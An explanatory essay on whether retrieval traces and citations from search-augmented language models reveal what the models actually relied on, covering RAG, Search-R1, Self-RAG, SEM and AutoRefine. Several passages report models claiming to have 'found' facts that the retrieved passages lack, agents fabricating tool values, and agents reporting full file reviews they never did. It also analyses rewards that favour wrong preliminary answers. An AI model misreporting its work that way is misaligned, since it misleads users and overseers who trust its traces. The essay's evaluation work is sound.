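# Do retrieval traces explain what search-augmented language models do?

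## How models use outside evidence and what inspecting it means

Search-augmented language models search for information before they answer. Given a question, the model sends a query to a search engine or document collection, receives passages, and writes an answer with those passages in its context, often with citations. Most of this process leaves a text record, including the model's reasoning, its queries, the retrieved documents, any notes it wrote, the citations and the answer. A retrieval trace is the entire visible record of one such episode.

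Since at least 2020, designers of search-augmented models have hoped that retrieval records would let readers see where an answer came from and let operators change the system's answers by changing its sources. The hope is reasonable, because a model with search gives users a page to check as well as an answer. But the record can include pages that had no influence on the answer.

### Memory in the weights, text on the page

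A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of adjustable numbers called weights or parameters. It takes in text and assigns a probability to each possible next word or piece of a word. Training adjusts the weights until these predictions fit a very large body of writing, and the model absorbs facts in the process. For example, *REALM* (Guu, Lee and colleagues, 2020) notes that BERT, an early Google model, fills the blank in "The ___ is the currency of the United Kingdom" with "pound", without consulting any outside text. Knowledge stored in the weights is called parametric memory. It is hard to tell which weights store "pound" or what else the network stores, and updating the knowledge means training the network again.

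In 2020 research teams at Google and Facebook proposed much the same remedy, which was to keep some of the knowledge outside the network, as ordinary text, and fetch it when needed. Google's version was REALM. Facebook's gave the technique its name, retrieval-augmented generation or RAG, in a paper by Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. They cut a December 2018 copy of Wikipedia into 21 million chunks of 100 words. One component, the retriever, turns the question and every chunk into lists of numbers, arranged so that related texts get similar lists, and picks out the five or ten closest chunks. A second component, the generator, is a language model that reads the question together with a chunk and writes the answer. The system then adds up over the retrieved passages:

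p(answer | question) ≈ Σ p(passage | question) × p(answer | question, passage)

The first factor is the retriever's relevance score for the passage. The second is the probability the generator assigns to the answer given that passage. Nobody labels the right passage during this training. The system learns to favour passages that make the correct answer more probable.

The 2020 design enters each passage into the sum separately, so the weights partly show which passage the output relied on at each word. When Lewis and colleagues used it to write a quiz clue about Hemingway, the weight shifted towards a passage mentioning *The Sun Also Rises* at the word "Sun", then evened out across the passages. The generator had relied on the passage to start the title but could finish it from what it had learned in training. Given the opening words alone, its underlying model completed the title without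 any passage. Many later systems don't provide even this partial view, because they use what Cheng, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Knowledge-Oriented Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, call input-layer integration. Software pastes the documents and the question into one long input, and the system produces no weight for each passage.

### Agents that search, and what their training rewards

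Basic RAG retrieves text once before the model writes its answer, while a search agent issues its own queries, reads the results, and either searches again or answers. *Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical loop. The model first writes some reasoning inside a pair of markers. If the reasoning identifies a missing fact, the model writes a query inside another pair. When the query's closing marker appears, software pauses the model, runs the search, adds the top results to the running text, and resumes the model. The loop ends when the model writes a final answer or reaches a cap on the number of actions. If the model produces neither a query nor an answer, the software inserts the words "My action is not correct. Let me rethink." A line in the trace that looks like the model correcting its own mistake may therefore have been inserted by the software.

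Models learn this routine through reinforcement learning. The model attempts a question, a scoring rule gives the attempt a number, and an update to the weights makes high-scoring attempts more likely. Search-R1 bases the score only on whether the final answer exactly matches a reference answer. This answer-only reward does not depend on the queries, the reasoning, or whether the passages support the answer. The update is computed only on the text the model wrote, which excludes the retrieved passages. Answer-only rewards belong to a broader family called reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards. *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026) describes this family as now in use for training search agents.

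In two of the sample runs that Jin and colleagues print, the score for the final answer doesn't reflect how well the evidence supports it. Asked for the title of Weezer's debut album, the model found a passage on the band's "self-titled debut studio album", often called "The Blue Album", and answered "Weezer". The reference answer was "The Blue Album", so the model's answer was marked wrong even though the passage supported it. In the other run, the question was whose death, dramatized in a stage play, helped end the death penalty in Australia. The passage in the printed trace covers Ronald Ryan's hanging, the protests and the abolition, but doesn't mention a play. The model wrote that it had "found out" all of this, including the play, and answered "Ronald Ryan", which matched the reference answer. Answer-only reward may still be a good way to get right answers, but it doesn't directly reward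 accuracy in the rest of the trace.

### Where the hope comes from

The claim that retrieval makes models interpretable goes back to the opening lines of the REALM paper, where Guu and colleagues set out to capture knowledge "in a more modular and interpretable way". They argue that retrieval exposes the role of world knowledge because the model has to choose what to fetch before each prediction. They add that users would need to know where a predicted answer came from before they could trust it. Lewis and colleagues promise slightly more. They say that with a retrieval-based memory, people can revise knowledge directly, and "accessed knowledge can be inspected and interpreted". They call the document index human-readable, which gives the model "a form of interpretability", and human-writable, because editing a document changes what the system draws on. In their broader impact statement,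 they also claim "more control and interpretability".

"Accessed" here means only that the retriever fetched a document. Anyone can inspect that document, but doing so doesn't show whether or how the generator used it.

Lewis and colleagues tested whether the retrieved documents control the model's answers. They built a second index from a December 2016 copy of Wikipedia to compare with their 2018 index, listed 82 world leaders who had changed between the two dates, and asked the same model questions such as "Who is the President of Peru?" with each index. The model named 70% of the 2016 leaders correctly with the 2016 index and 68% of the 2018 leaders with the 2018 index. When the index and leaders did not match, accuracy fell to 12% for 2016 leaders with the 2018 index and 4% for 2018 leaders with the 2016 index. The model's weights stayed the same, so the difference had to come from the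 documents.

This is strong evidence that a library can steer a model. It is weaker evidence about any single passage, because the swap replaced the whole library at once. It also doesn't explain the 12%. A 2018 article about a presidency will often name the previous president too, so the old name may have come from the retrieved text or from the generator's memory, and we can't determine which from an accuracy figure.

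Both papers contain hints that the models still rely partly on memory. Guu and colleagues tried a similar swap and reported one example where the answer changed and one where it didn't. Asked to complete "Jennifer ___ formed the production company Excellent Cadaver", REALM produced "Lawrence" once it had a 2020 Wikipedia that contained the relevant page. Asked who the prime minister of the United Kingdom was, it answered "Thatcher" with both the old and new corpus. On a set of real Google queries, Lewis and colleagues found that RAG answered correctly in 11.8% of cases where no retrieved document contained the answer. They fairly count this as an advantage, since a system that can only copy spans out of documents would score zero, and a passage may hold useful clues without holding the answer. But the traces in those cases show a correct answer beside passages that do not state it.

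Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022) extended the hope to agents in *ReAct*, a way of prompting a model to alternate written thoughts with actions such as searching Wikipedia. They wrote that people can "readily distinguish" what comes from the model's internal knowledge and what comes from outside, and can read the traces to understand "the decision basis of model actions". They also proposed a new way to control an agent, in which a person edits one of its thoughts midway to change what it does next. In a hand-checked sample of 50 runs with correct answers, 6% contained invented reasoning or facts, against 14% for a model that reasoned without searching. However, this check covered only whether the text of the trace was true, and a trace can be true without being the basis of the decision.

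*On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) tested whether ReAct succeeds on planning tasks, such as the text game AlfWorld, because it interleaves reasoning with actions. It found that the success came instead from the close resemblance between the worked examples in the prompt and the task at hand. The result may not carry over to search, since planning in a game differs from looking up facts. Still, it shows that when a model writes its reasons and then succeeds, the reasons did not necessarily produce the success.

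### The search log and the model's own account

A retrieval trace combines text from two sources. The surrounding software records the search log, which lists the queries sent and the documents returned or opened. The model writes the reasoning, notes, citations and answer.

The log is very strong evidence of what text reached the model. In a loop like Search-R1's, the software itself pastes in the results, so a passage that it never pasted in was not available in that episode. The log doesn't show whether a passage mattered, because a passage the model relied on looks the same there as one it ignored. *Large Language Models with Controllable Working Memory* (2022) found that models tend to ignore text supplied with a question, especially text that conflicts with what they learned in training, and that irrelevant text can sway them.

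The model's own account can be wrong even about what it saw. In another run printed by Jin and colleagues, the model was asked who directed a film starring Steve Cochran and the actor who played Sheriff Roy Coffee in *Bonanza*. It correctly identified the actor as Ray Teal, then ran the same search for a joint film twice and got the same unhelpful passage each time. Its fourth query asked for a film "directed by Sam Peckinpah", a name that had appeared nowhere in the printed results. The search returned a passage about Peckinpah's career, and the model wrote, "I found out that Sam Peckinpah directed the film 'The Wild Bunch'", which it said starred both men. The printed passage doesn't mention either actor or that film, though the paper prints excerpts, so the full results may have held more. The reference answer was Louis King. The model most likely drew Peckinpah's name from its weights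 and then presented it as something it had found, though the trace alone cannot prove that.

Work from September 2026 suggests that this was not limited to one small model. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) tested agents when a tool, such as a lookup service, failed to return a value. In 10–25% of cases, depending on the prompt, the agent either stated a value that it had never received or invented a reason for withholding one. The rate depended almost entirely on whether the tool's response indicated the failure, and adding one sentence to the prompt that named a failure state cut the dishonesty by an order of magnitude. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) gave agents sets of files to review. In 67.9% of runs, the agent left at least one required file entirely unread. Between 59% and 96% of these incomplete runs, depending on the model, ended in a misleading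 report, in which the agent claimed a full review or didn't mention the gap. Neither experiment involved searching for facts to answer a question, so the percentages should not be applied to that task. But the method that exposed the errors in both, comparing what the agent said with what it had actually received, does apply.

A model's explanation of why it gave an answer can't be checked against the log, because the log doesn't record reasons. Research on written reasoning in general has found that it can misdescribe the process behind an answer.

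### Exposure, support, influence

It helps to ask whether a passage in a trace was in the model's context (exposure), whether it backs the claim (support), and whether it changed the answer (influence).

Support is a relation between two pieces of text, and a person can judge it by reading both. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (2023) calls this corroborative attribution and notes that the same sources would support a sentence whichever model wrote it. Influence, or contributive attribution, is specific to one model. The 2023 paper defined it for the documents a model trained on, and Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, applied the idea to the text a model is given as context. In their example, a model misreads a sentence in an article and writes something false. Nothing in the article supports the statement, but the misread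 sentence caused it. An article can also support a statement without influencing it, when the model states from memory a fact that the article contains.

Since influence is causal, it calls for a comparison with what the model would have done otherwise. REALM already had a measure of this kind, which Guu and colleagues called retrieval utility:

RU = log p(correct word | passage, input) − log p(correct word | empty document, input)

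A positive value means the passage made the correct word more likely. A value near zero means the model would have done about as well without the passage, whatever it contained. Cohen-Wang and colleagues compute a similar difference for the response the model actually gave. They remove the sources that supposedly mattered and measure how far the probability of that response falls. They argue that if a source really led to a statement, removing it should have a substantial effect. Any such rerun, in which an experimenter changes one part of the model's input and observes what else changes, is called an intervention.

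### What a citation would have to do

Most readers meet these distinctions in citations, where they are easiest to miss. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two properties that earlier work often conflated. A citation is correct if the cited document supports the statement. It is faithful if the document was retrieved for the model (exposure), supports the statement (support) and causally affected it (influence).

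In their example, a model answers the question "What is the capital of Germany?" with "Berlin" and cites two documents. Document 1 states that the capital of Germany is Berlin. Document 2 states that Berlin has the best night-life. If the model took its answer from document 1, the citation to that document is both correct and faithful. But practically any language model can answer this question from memory. The model may have produced "Berlin" that way and then searched for a document that agreed, in which case the same citation is correct but unfaithful. The citation to document 2 is incorrect, and a likely explanation is that the model matched only the word "Berlin". Producing the answer first and then attaching a passage that appears to fit is called post-rationalization, which Khan and Bhuyan describe as citing "whatever passage looks close enough".

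Readers can't tell a faithful citation to document 1 from an unfaithful one by reading the answer, because both appear as the same text. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) calls the faithfulness of citations "a critical, unverified assumption" of systems that offer them.

Whether the model worked from document 1 or from memory hardly matters for a question about capitals, as long as the document does give Berlin as the answer. Wallat and colleagues have law and medicine in mind, where the documents are complex, checking support takes expertise, and a model's prior beliefs can influence its answer. In those fields, a citation reassures readers partly because it suggests that the model worked from the source. If the model answered from memory and found the source afterwards, readers can still check the source, but they no longer have that reason to trust the answer.

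Wallat and colleagues do not think that a single test could establish faithfulness, and offer two conditions that any faithful citation has to meet:

1. If someone alters the relevant information in the cited document, the model should either change its statement or arrive at it some other way, from different evidence or from memory.
2. If someone adds irrelevant documents and the answer stays the same, the citation should stay the same too.

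A citation that fails either condition is unfaithful, but one that passes both may still be unfaithful. The first condition is hard to apply from outside the model. Suppose document 1 is changed to say that the capital is Bonn, and the model still answers "Berlin". The model may never have used the document, or it may have used the original but not relied on the altered text and fallen back on memory, which the condition allows. The second condition can be checked from the outputs alone. The paper tests this one by planting a few words from an answer in documents that do not support that answer. This approach assumes, as the paper acknowledges, that an extra document does not change how the model reaches the answer.

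### What control would mean

The other half of the 2020 hope was control. The testable claim is that changing, removing or adding a source, or setting how heavily the model relies on its sources, has a predictable effect on its answers. Sometimes the predictable effect is no change. *Large Language Models with Controllable Working Memory* calls a model controllable if it follows relevant text even when that text contradicts its memory, and robust if irrelevant text doesn't affect its answers. A model that followed every page it was given would be controllable but not robust. REALM's persistent "Thatcher" answer is a failure of controllability.

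Researchers have begun to test the last item on that list, a setting for reliance. *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?* (2026) describes how Minder and colleagues found a one-dimensional "knob" inside language models. Turning it, by editing the network's internal activity, shifts answers towards the supplied text or towards memory. The paper cautions that an intervention can change the answer without establishing that the unedited model uses the same mechanism to choose, which applies to other interventions too. So an operator could control a system and still be unable to explain any particular answer it gave. Conversely, a trace could accurately show that the model relied on its memory without giving the operator a way to change that.

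Researchers have tested all this one case at a time, and they probably have to. How much a passage influences an answer depends on what the model already knows, so the same system may need its passage to answer a question about an actress's production company but ignore it for one about a prime minister. Training matters too, because rewarding right answers and rewarding good notes affect different parts of the trace. And each intervention tests only one link, whether a document, a citation, a saved line of reasoning or a signal inside the network, and can miss what happens at the others. A finding that one model's citations follow its evidence therefore doesn't show that its notes do, or that another model's citations would. Testing either requires changing the evidence there too and rerunning the model.

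## Training a model to decide when to search

Search-R1's training reward depends only on the final answer, so it doesn't penalize searching. Other designers have trained models to search only when they can't answer from parametric memory. They do this mainly because searches take time and money, and because irrelevant passages can mislead a model that would have answered correctly without them.

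Even when a model is trained to search only when it lacks the answer, its search log is a poor guide to what it knew. An empty log doesn't necessarily mean that the model knew the answer, or a query that it needed outside evidence, because search decisions also depend on the wording of the question, the prompt and the reward used in training. They depend too on a setting that selective retrieval gives the operator for how often the model searches. That setting mostly works, though it needs tuning.

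### Self-RAG's reflection tokens

Asai, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Self-RAG*, added new entries to a language model's vocabulary, which they call reflection tokens. The model writes these tokens into its output alongside the ordinary text. They come in four types:

- **Retrieve** (yes, no, or continue with the passage already fetched): would outside documents help with what comes next?
- **Relevant** (yes or no): does the passage contain useful information?
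- **Supported** (fully, partially or not at all): does the passage back what the model has just written?
- **Useful** (1 to 5): is the response helpful, whether or not it is true?

When the model calls for retrieval, software fetches several passages. The model drafts a separate continuation from each passage and marks each draft with the other tokens. A scoring rule then selects among the drafts.

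Asai and colleagues used GPT-4 to label the training data. For the retrieve token, GPT-4 judged whether "finding some external documents from the web" would help produce a better response. They collected between about 4,000 and 20,000 labels for each type of reflection token and trained a smaller model, the critic, to reproduce them. The critic matched GPT-4's retrieve labels 93.8% of the time. It then inserted reflection tokens into about 150,000 sample responses, and the final model learned to predict this annotated text one token at a time.

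This procedure doesn't check what the final model knows. One training example asks when season 7 of *The Walking Dead* came out, and its retrieve label is "yes". The label reflects a judgement that documents would help with such a question. It would still be "yes" if the final model already knew the date.

### What the threshold does

An operator can let the model write the retrieve token itself or can set a threshold, δ. With a threshold, the software triggers a search when

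p(yes) / (p(yes) + p(no)) > δ

where p(yes) and p(no) are the probabilities that the model gives to the two values of the retrieve token. Here is how the rule would treat three questions, with invented probabilities:

| Question | p(yes) | p(no) | Ratio | δ = 0.2 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is the capital of France? | 0.08 | 0.72 | 0.10 | memory | memory | memory |
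| When did season 7 of *The Walking Dead* come out? | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.40 | search | memory | memory |
| Who is the author of *The Lie*? | 0.56 | 0.24 | 0.70 | search | search | memory |

Raising δ from 0.2 to 0.5 stops the search for the television question. The weights haven't changed, so the model contains the same information about the series as before. The search is missing from the second trace because the operator changed δ, so someone who saw only that trace would be wrong to take the missing search as a sign that the model had the information it needed.

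Zhang, Fang and Chen (2024), in *RetrievalQA*, measured how the threshold affects the 7-billion-parameter (7B) version of Self-RAG. They used 1,271 questions, mostly about recent events and obscure subjects, that GPT-4 had failed to answer without documents. An answer counted as correct if it contained the reference answer.

| Threshold | Questions searched | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 100% | 31.9% |
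| 0.5 | 23.0% | 10.6% |
| 0.75 | 0% | 6.0% |
| None (the model writes the token) | 0.4% | 6.0% |

Raising the threshold reduces the number of searches, as intended, and on questions like these it also reduces the number of correct answers. But equal increases in the threshold have very unequal effects. The figures imply that 77% of the questions had a ratio between 0.25 and 0.5 and that none had a ratio above 0.75, which an operator could hardly have guessed in advance. A threshold of 0.5 is also not equivalent to letting the model choose, probably because the ratio compares only "yes" with "no", while a model writing freely can start its answer without writing either.

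How much accuracy drops when a model searches less also depends on the task. Asai and colleagues found a larger drop on PopQA, a set of questions about obscure people and things, than on PubHealth, a set of health claims to mark true or false. They used a threshold of 0.2 for most tasks. For ASQA, which asks for long answers with citations, they set it to 0 so that the model would always search.

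The score a model uses to decide when to search limits how good those decisions can be. *Open-RAG* (2024) compared Self-RAG's retrieve probability with a different confidence score on three question sets, and the new score gave higher accuracy at any given search frequency. So Self-RAG's probability was not the best available guide to which questions needed a search, even when the model searched the right number of times.

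### What the weights do

The other run-time settings affect which draft the model keeps. With the default weights, the score for a draft is

score = p(draft | question, passage) + 1.0 × relevant + 1.0 × supported + 0.5 × useful

Each of the last three terms comes from the probabilities of the reflection tokens. The "supported" term, for example, is the probability of "fully supported" plus half the probability of "partially supported".

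With these defaults, the 7B model scored 66.9% and the 13B model 70.3% on ASQA for citation precision, which measures whether the cited passages fully support the claims. Alpaca 7B, an ordinary instruction-following model given retrieved passages, scored 5.5%. When Asai and colleagues raised the weight on "supported", citation precision increased but a measure of fluency fell, since longer and more fluent answers tend to contain more claims that the passages don't fully support. An operator can adjust this weight without retraining the model.

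The weight, though, favours drafts that the model itself has marked as supported, and those marks can be wrong. When asked who wrote *The Lie*, Self-RAG retrieved a passage about *Lying*, a book by Sam Harris. It answered "Sam Harris" and marked the passage relevant and the answer fully supported. Human annotators rejected both marks. The passage very likely influenced the answer, since it contains Harris's name, but it doesn't support the answer. A higher weight on "supported" would have favoured this draft.

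### SEM: a reward for not searching

Self-RAG learned when to search by imitation. By 2025 several teams were using reinforcement learning to tie that decision to whether the model could answer from memory. In *SEM*, Sha, Cui and Wang (2025) trained Qwen models on a mix of questions from MMLU and MuSiQue. The models could answer most of the multiple-choice exam questions in MMLU from memory, but not most of those in MuSiQue, which require several linked facts.

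SEM's model has to write a preliminary answer before any search. It can then stop, or it can send a query, read the result and write a second answer. If the output follows the required format, the reward is:

- F1(first answer), if the first answer is good enough and the model did not search
- F1(second answer), if the first answer is not good enough and the model searched
- 0 otherwise

F1 measures how much the words in an answer overlap with those in the reference answer, on a scale from 0 to 1. An answer is "good enough" if its F1 reaches a fixed value.

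This looks like a reward for knowing when to search, but it draws the line in an odd place. To simplify, treat every answer as simply right or wrong. Let p be the chance that the first answer is right, and q the chance that a search leads to a right second answer, whatever the first one was. Stopping earns p on average. Searching earns (1 − p) × q, because a search after a right first answer earns nothing. So searching pays only when

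p < q / (1 + q)

If searches succeed half the time, the cut-off is a one-third chance of being right. A model with a 40% chance does better by stopping, even though its answer is probably wrong.

The preliminary answer would be very useful to an inspector if it recorded the model's best answer before it saw any passages. But when the model is going to search anyway, the reward favors a wrong preliminary answer, because a correct one cancels it. The trained models may not have learned to exploit this incentive. One way to find out would be to compare their preliminary answers with the answers they give when they have no search tool.

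The closest baseline to the models before SEM training is naive RAG, which uses the same models without the reinforcement learning. The training data did not include GSM8K, a set of school maths problems.

| Question set | Model size | Search rate, naive RAG → SEM | Exact match, naive RAG → SEM |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue | 7B | 90.6% → 97.4% | 7.2% → 15.6% |
| MuSiQue | 14B | 82.3% → 97.1% | 13.5% → 20.6% |
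| MMLU | 7B | 48.0% → 1.8% | 12.5% → 70.9% |
| MMLU | 14B | 11.7% → 0.1% | 70.5% → 75.6% |
| GSM8K | 7B | 61.6% → 14.6% | 12.5% → 71.8% |
| GSM8K | 14B | 14.7% → 0.8% | 83.9% → 79.4% |

The 7B baseline scores 12.48% on both MMLU and GSM8K, which looks like an error, so the 14B rows are the safer comparison. At 14B, SEM gained accuracy on both training sets but lost 4.6 points on the maths problems. The maths gap was larger at 7B against another baseline, ReSearch, which solved 82.6% of the problems, about 11 points more than SEM. ReSearch did this even though its training went wrong in this setup and left the 7B model almost never searching.

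The MMLU rows also show that a model may skip a search even when it doesn't know the answer. SEM's 14B model searched on 0.1% of those questions and answered 75.6% correctly, so it gave wrong answers without searching on at least 24% of them. The 7B model did so on at least 27%. Some of those errors may be reasoning failures that no search would have fixed, but the model still didn't know the answer. It may have learned to recognise exam questions rather than the limits of its memory. The training mix makes this easy, since multiple-choice exam questions look very different from MuSiQue's questions, which require chaining facts together.

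### MMSearch-R1: a penalty for searching

*MMSearch-R1* (Wu, Deng and colleagues, 2025) covers questions about images, such as which aircraft a photograph shows or who designed it. The model can look up the image, send a text query, or do both, with at most two searches per question.

They sorted the training questions by having a model already trained on the full collection try each one eight times. If any attempt succeeded without a search, the question counted as search-free. If only attempts with a search succeeded, it counted as search-required. If all eight failed, they discarded it. The final set had about 3,400 search-required and 1,600 search-free questions. This method comes much closer to measuring the model's knowledge than relying on GPT-4's judgment does, although one lucky guess in eight was enough to make a question search-free.

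The reward is

reward = 0.9 × accuracy × search penalty + 0.1 × format

Accuracy is 1 for an exact match and 0 otherwise, and the penalty applies only when the model searched. Wu and colleagues set the penalty factor to 0.1. Taken literally, the formula would cut the reward for a correct, well-formatted answer from 1.0 to 0.19. If the factor means a deduction of one tenth, the reward falls only to 0.91. The second reading fits better with their finding that training with the penalty reached a reward comparable to training without it.

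Under the milder version, searching gives a higher expected reward when p < 0.9 × r, where p is the chance of being right from memory and r is the chance of being right after a search. If r is one half, the cut-off is 0.45. So a model with a 40% chance of being right from memory should search under this reward but not under SEM's. The search logs would differ even though the model's knowledge is the same.

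After training, the 7B model averaged 54.6% accuracy over five test sets, with a search ratio of 67.1%. The untrained model of the same size, made to search exactly twice per question, scored 51.6% with a ratio of 100%. The trained model's ratio ranged from 42.5% on one set to 88.5% on another that draws on recent news, which is roughly the pattern one would hope for. Wu and colleagues define the ratio both as the share of responses with any search and as the share of the allowed searches that the model made, so the 67.1% may not mean that a third of the questions went unsearched.

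Searching less did not visibly reduce accuracy here, but the comparison favors selective search because training also improved the model's queries and its reading of the results. The trained model beat the untrained one even when both had to search twice on every question. A better test is to repeat the training without the search penalty or without the balanced question set. Both versions searched almost all the time and earned slightly higher rewards. For the version without a penalty, some of the extra reward is automatic, because it no longer loses points for searching. The loss of accuracy from selective search was probably small, but these rewards are not enough to determine its size.

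### When a model does not search

The best evidence that search decisions track what a model knows comes from commercial products. In *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?*, Pathirage and Srijomkwan (2026) wrote 200 questions about widely known facts and 200 about news from 17 and 18 November 2025, which they believed was after the models' training had ended. GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast searched on 90–92% of the news questions and 1% of the questions about widely known facts. Without a search tool, all five models tested answered at least 98.5% of the widely known questions correctly, so when these two models didn't search on those questions, they could almost always answer without it.

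*Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) reports that responses scored higher on every quality measure when the model had chosen not to search than when it had chosen to. We would expect this result if models are good at detecting when memory is enough, but also if they skip searching on easier requests.

But the wording of the news questions often hinted that a search was needed. About 58% of them contained a time expression, such as a year or the word "recent", compared with only one of the 200 widely known questions. GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast searched on 98–99% of the news questions with such an expression and on 77–82% of those without one. Some of their apparent self-knowledge was therefore a response to wording, though they were still fairly selective without the cue.

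The prompt also affects whether a model decides to search. Zhang and colleagues asked five models whether they needed to retrieve documents for each question, and the answer was yes 65.8% of the time on average. Adding the current date to the prompt raised this to 72.4%, although the date doesn't change which facts a model has stored. *Characterizing Web Search* likewise found that search decisions depend on the instructions in the surrounding software as well as on the model.

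Mistral Small, a third product in Pathirage and Srijomkwan's test, did not search on 152 of 191 news questions. It answered 42 of those correctly and 20 incorrectly, and on the other 90 it chose the option "not enough information to answer". The search log is empty in all 152 cases, whatever the outcome. In the 90 abstentions, the model may well have detected that it lacked the answer but not used the tool, though it may also just abstain a lot. Self-RAG did worse on Zhang and colleagues' questions. When it was left to generate its own retrieve token, it searched on about five of the 1,271 questions and got 94% of the whole set wrong.

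### When a model does search

A query in the log doesn't show that the model needed the result. In *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) tested this on questions that a model had handled correctly. They removed its searches one at a time, starting with the last, and made it answer with what was left. They counted the fewest searches that still gave a correct response as the number needed. Across six models, the average was 0.62 searches per question when 0.36 would have been enough, an excess of about 70%.

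The true excess may be smaller. The method gives a model several chances to answer with fewer searches and accepts the lowest number that works, so lucky guesses make searches look unnecessary. It also covers only questions that the model got right. Even so, the finding is direct evidence that many searches in successful traces weren't needed to get the right answer.

How often a model searches also depends on what the search engine returns. When Xie and colleagues replaced Wikipedia with a noisy collection of web pages, the models searched much more, and the computation per correct response rose to about 3.6 times its previous level. A long list of queries may therefore reflect a poor document collection more than gaps in the model's memory.

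An unnecessary search can still change the answer. Half of Xie and colleagues' questions, such as "How many eggs do tigers lay?", had no proper answer, and the right response was to decline or point out the problem. Giving nine models a search tool raised their average accuracy on the answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8% but lowered their rate of correct abstention from 54.7% to 47.7%. Instructions can partly reverse this drop. Telling six of the models with search that abstaining was acceptable raised their correct abstention from 50.2% to 60.2% and lowered their accuracy on the answerable questions by 1.5 points.

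Asai and colleagues offer some evidence that Self-RAG uses the passages it retrieves. On two question sets, only 2% of its correct answers were missing from those passages, compared with 15–20% for the other models they checked. The passages therefore support nearly all of its correct answers, but this doesn't establish that they influenced the answers, because the model might have given some of them without retrieval.

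## Training a model to search and refine evidence

After a search, a model has to find the useful sentence among several hundred words of retrieved text, and the trace often doesn't show which sentence it picked. One remedy is to have the model write down what it takes from the documents before it continues. In *Search and Refine During Think*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2025) added this step to a loop like Search-R1's and called the result AutoRefine. They mainly wanted to improve accuracy, but they also suggest that the design may inspire "more interpretable and controllable reasoning frameworks".

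The notes are associated with better answers and are much quicker to read than the documents. They are a less reliable account of where an answer came from, because AutoRefine's reward includes only a minimal check on them. Several later designs include stricter checks on the evidence, and a few reward the model for depending on it.

### One question, step by step

Shi and colleagues show a run on the question "Who is the father of the father of modern experimental psychology?" The model first writes that it will look up the father of modern experimental psychology, and sends a query. The software pastes in the results, including a passage on Wilhelm Maximilian Wundt, "widely regarded as the father of experimental psychology". The model then writes refined notes inside a new pair of markers, recording that Wilhelm Wundt holds this title. It searches for Wundt's father, receives a passage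 naming him as Maximilian Wundt, notes this, and answers "Maximilian Wundt", which matches the reference answer.

Search-R1 received the same first passage and answered "Wilhelm Wundt", who is the son. Its reasoning was gibberish, beginning "I have entrained myself with prepared oniosis", but the query that followed was sensible. The readable part of a trace can therefore be incoherent while the search still works. Other researchers have since tested the step consistency of Search-R1's traces.

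### Search-R1's training and AutoRefine's reward

Jin and colleagues kept Search-R1's training simple on purpose. Their prompt fixes the order of the parts (reasoning, query, answer) and leaves the content open. They give no reward for correct formatting, since the model already kept to the format. They also decided against training a second network to judge the attempts, because of the cost and because large-scale reinforcement learning is sensitive to the form of the reward. Training maximizes

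average reward − β × drift from the original model

where drift is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the model's word probabilities have moved from those it started with. This penalty is the only direct pressure against gibberish reasoning, and β is usually tiny (AutoRefine uses 0.001). With this recipe, Search-R1 beat the paper's retrieval baselines by an average of 41% with a 7B model and 20% with a 3B one.

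Reinforcement learning also needs a standard for judging each attempt. Jin and colleagues tried two ways of setting one. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) trains an extra network to predict the reward. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) has the model attempt the same question several times and compares the attempts. AutoRefine uses GRPO with five attempts per question.

Like SEM, AutoRefine scores an answer by F1, or word overlap:

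F1 = 2 × shared words / (words in the answer + words in the reference)

The reward for the whole attempt is then

- F1, if the answer shares any word with the reference
- 0.1, if it shares none but the notes contain every word of the reference
- 0 otherwise

Shi and colleagues describe the 0.1 as partial credit for a wrong answer with relevant notes. But their formula gives many wrong answers credit for shared words instead. The wrong answer "Wilhelm Wundt" earns 0.5 because it shares one word with the correct answer, "Maximilian Wundt". This is five times the reward for an attempt that puts the right name in its notes and then gives an unrelated answer.

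Here are four invented attempts at the Wundt question. GRPO turns each score into an advantage by subtracting the group's mean, 0.44, and dividing by its standard deviation, 0.41.

| Answer | Reference name in the notes | Score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximilian Wundt | makes no difference | 1 | 1.36 |
| Wundt | makes no difference | 0.67 | 0.55 |
| Gustav Fechner | yes | 0.1 | −0.83 |
| Gustav Fechner | no | 0 | −1.08 |

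Training raises the probability of the text in attempts with a positive advantage and lowers it in attempts with a negative one. The rule gives no further credit once the probability of a token (a word or piece of a word) has moved more than 20% in the favoured direction, which keeps any single update small. Every token the model wrote in an attempt gets the same advantage, whether in the reasoning, a query, the notes or the answer. The good notes in the third attempt therefore become less likely, along with the bad answer that followed them. Without the 0.1 bonus, both Fechner attempts would have an advantage of −0.96, so the bonus only makes the third attempt's advantage less negative.

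The reward for notes has a much larger effect when every answer in a group fails. If four attempts all score 0, the model learns nothing from the question because the scores don't differ. If one attempt scores 0.1 for its notes, its advantage is 1.73 and the others get −0.58. After normalization, this bonus of 0.1 counts for more than the full score did in the table. So the reward for notes probably has its strongest effect on questions the model can't yet answer.

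### What the notes add to accuracy

Shi and colleagues retrained the model without the bonus, and then without the notes as well. The figures are average exact match over seven question sets, for two versions of the same 3B model. The instruct version had already been trained to follow instructions.

| Training | Base | Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Full AutoRefine | 0.405 | 0.396 |
| Without the reward for notes | 0.376 | 0.360 |
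| Without the reward or the notes | 0.312 | 0.333 |

The gains are largest on questions that need facts from several articles. With the base model, exact match rose from 0.294 to 0.405 on HotpotQA, which contains such questions, but only from 0.585 to 0.620 on the simpler TriviaQA. The note-writing step accounts for about two thirds of the overall gain with the base model and less than half with the instruct model, so it's hard to say which component matters more in general.

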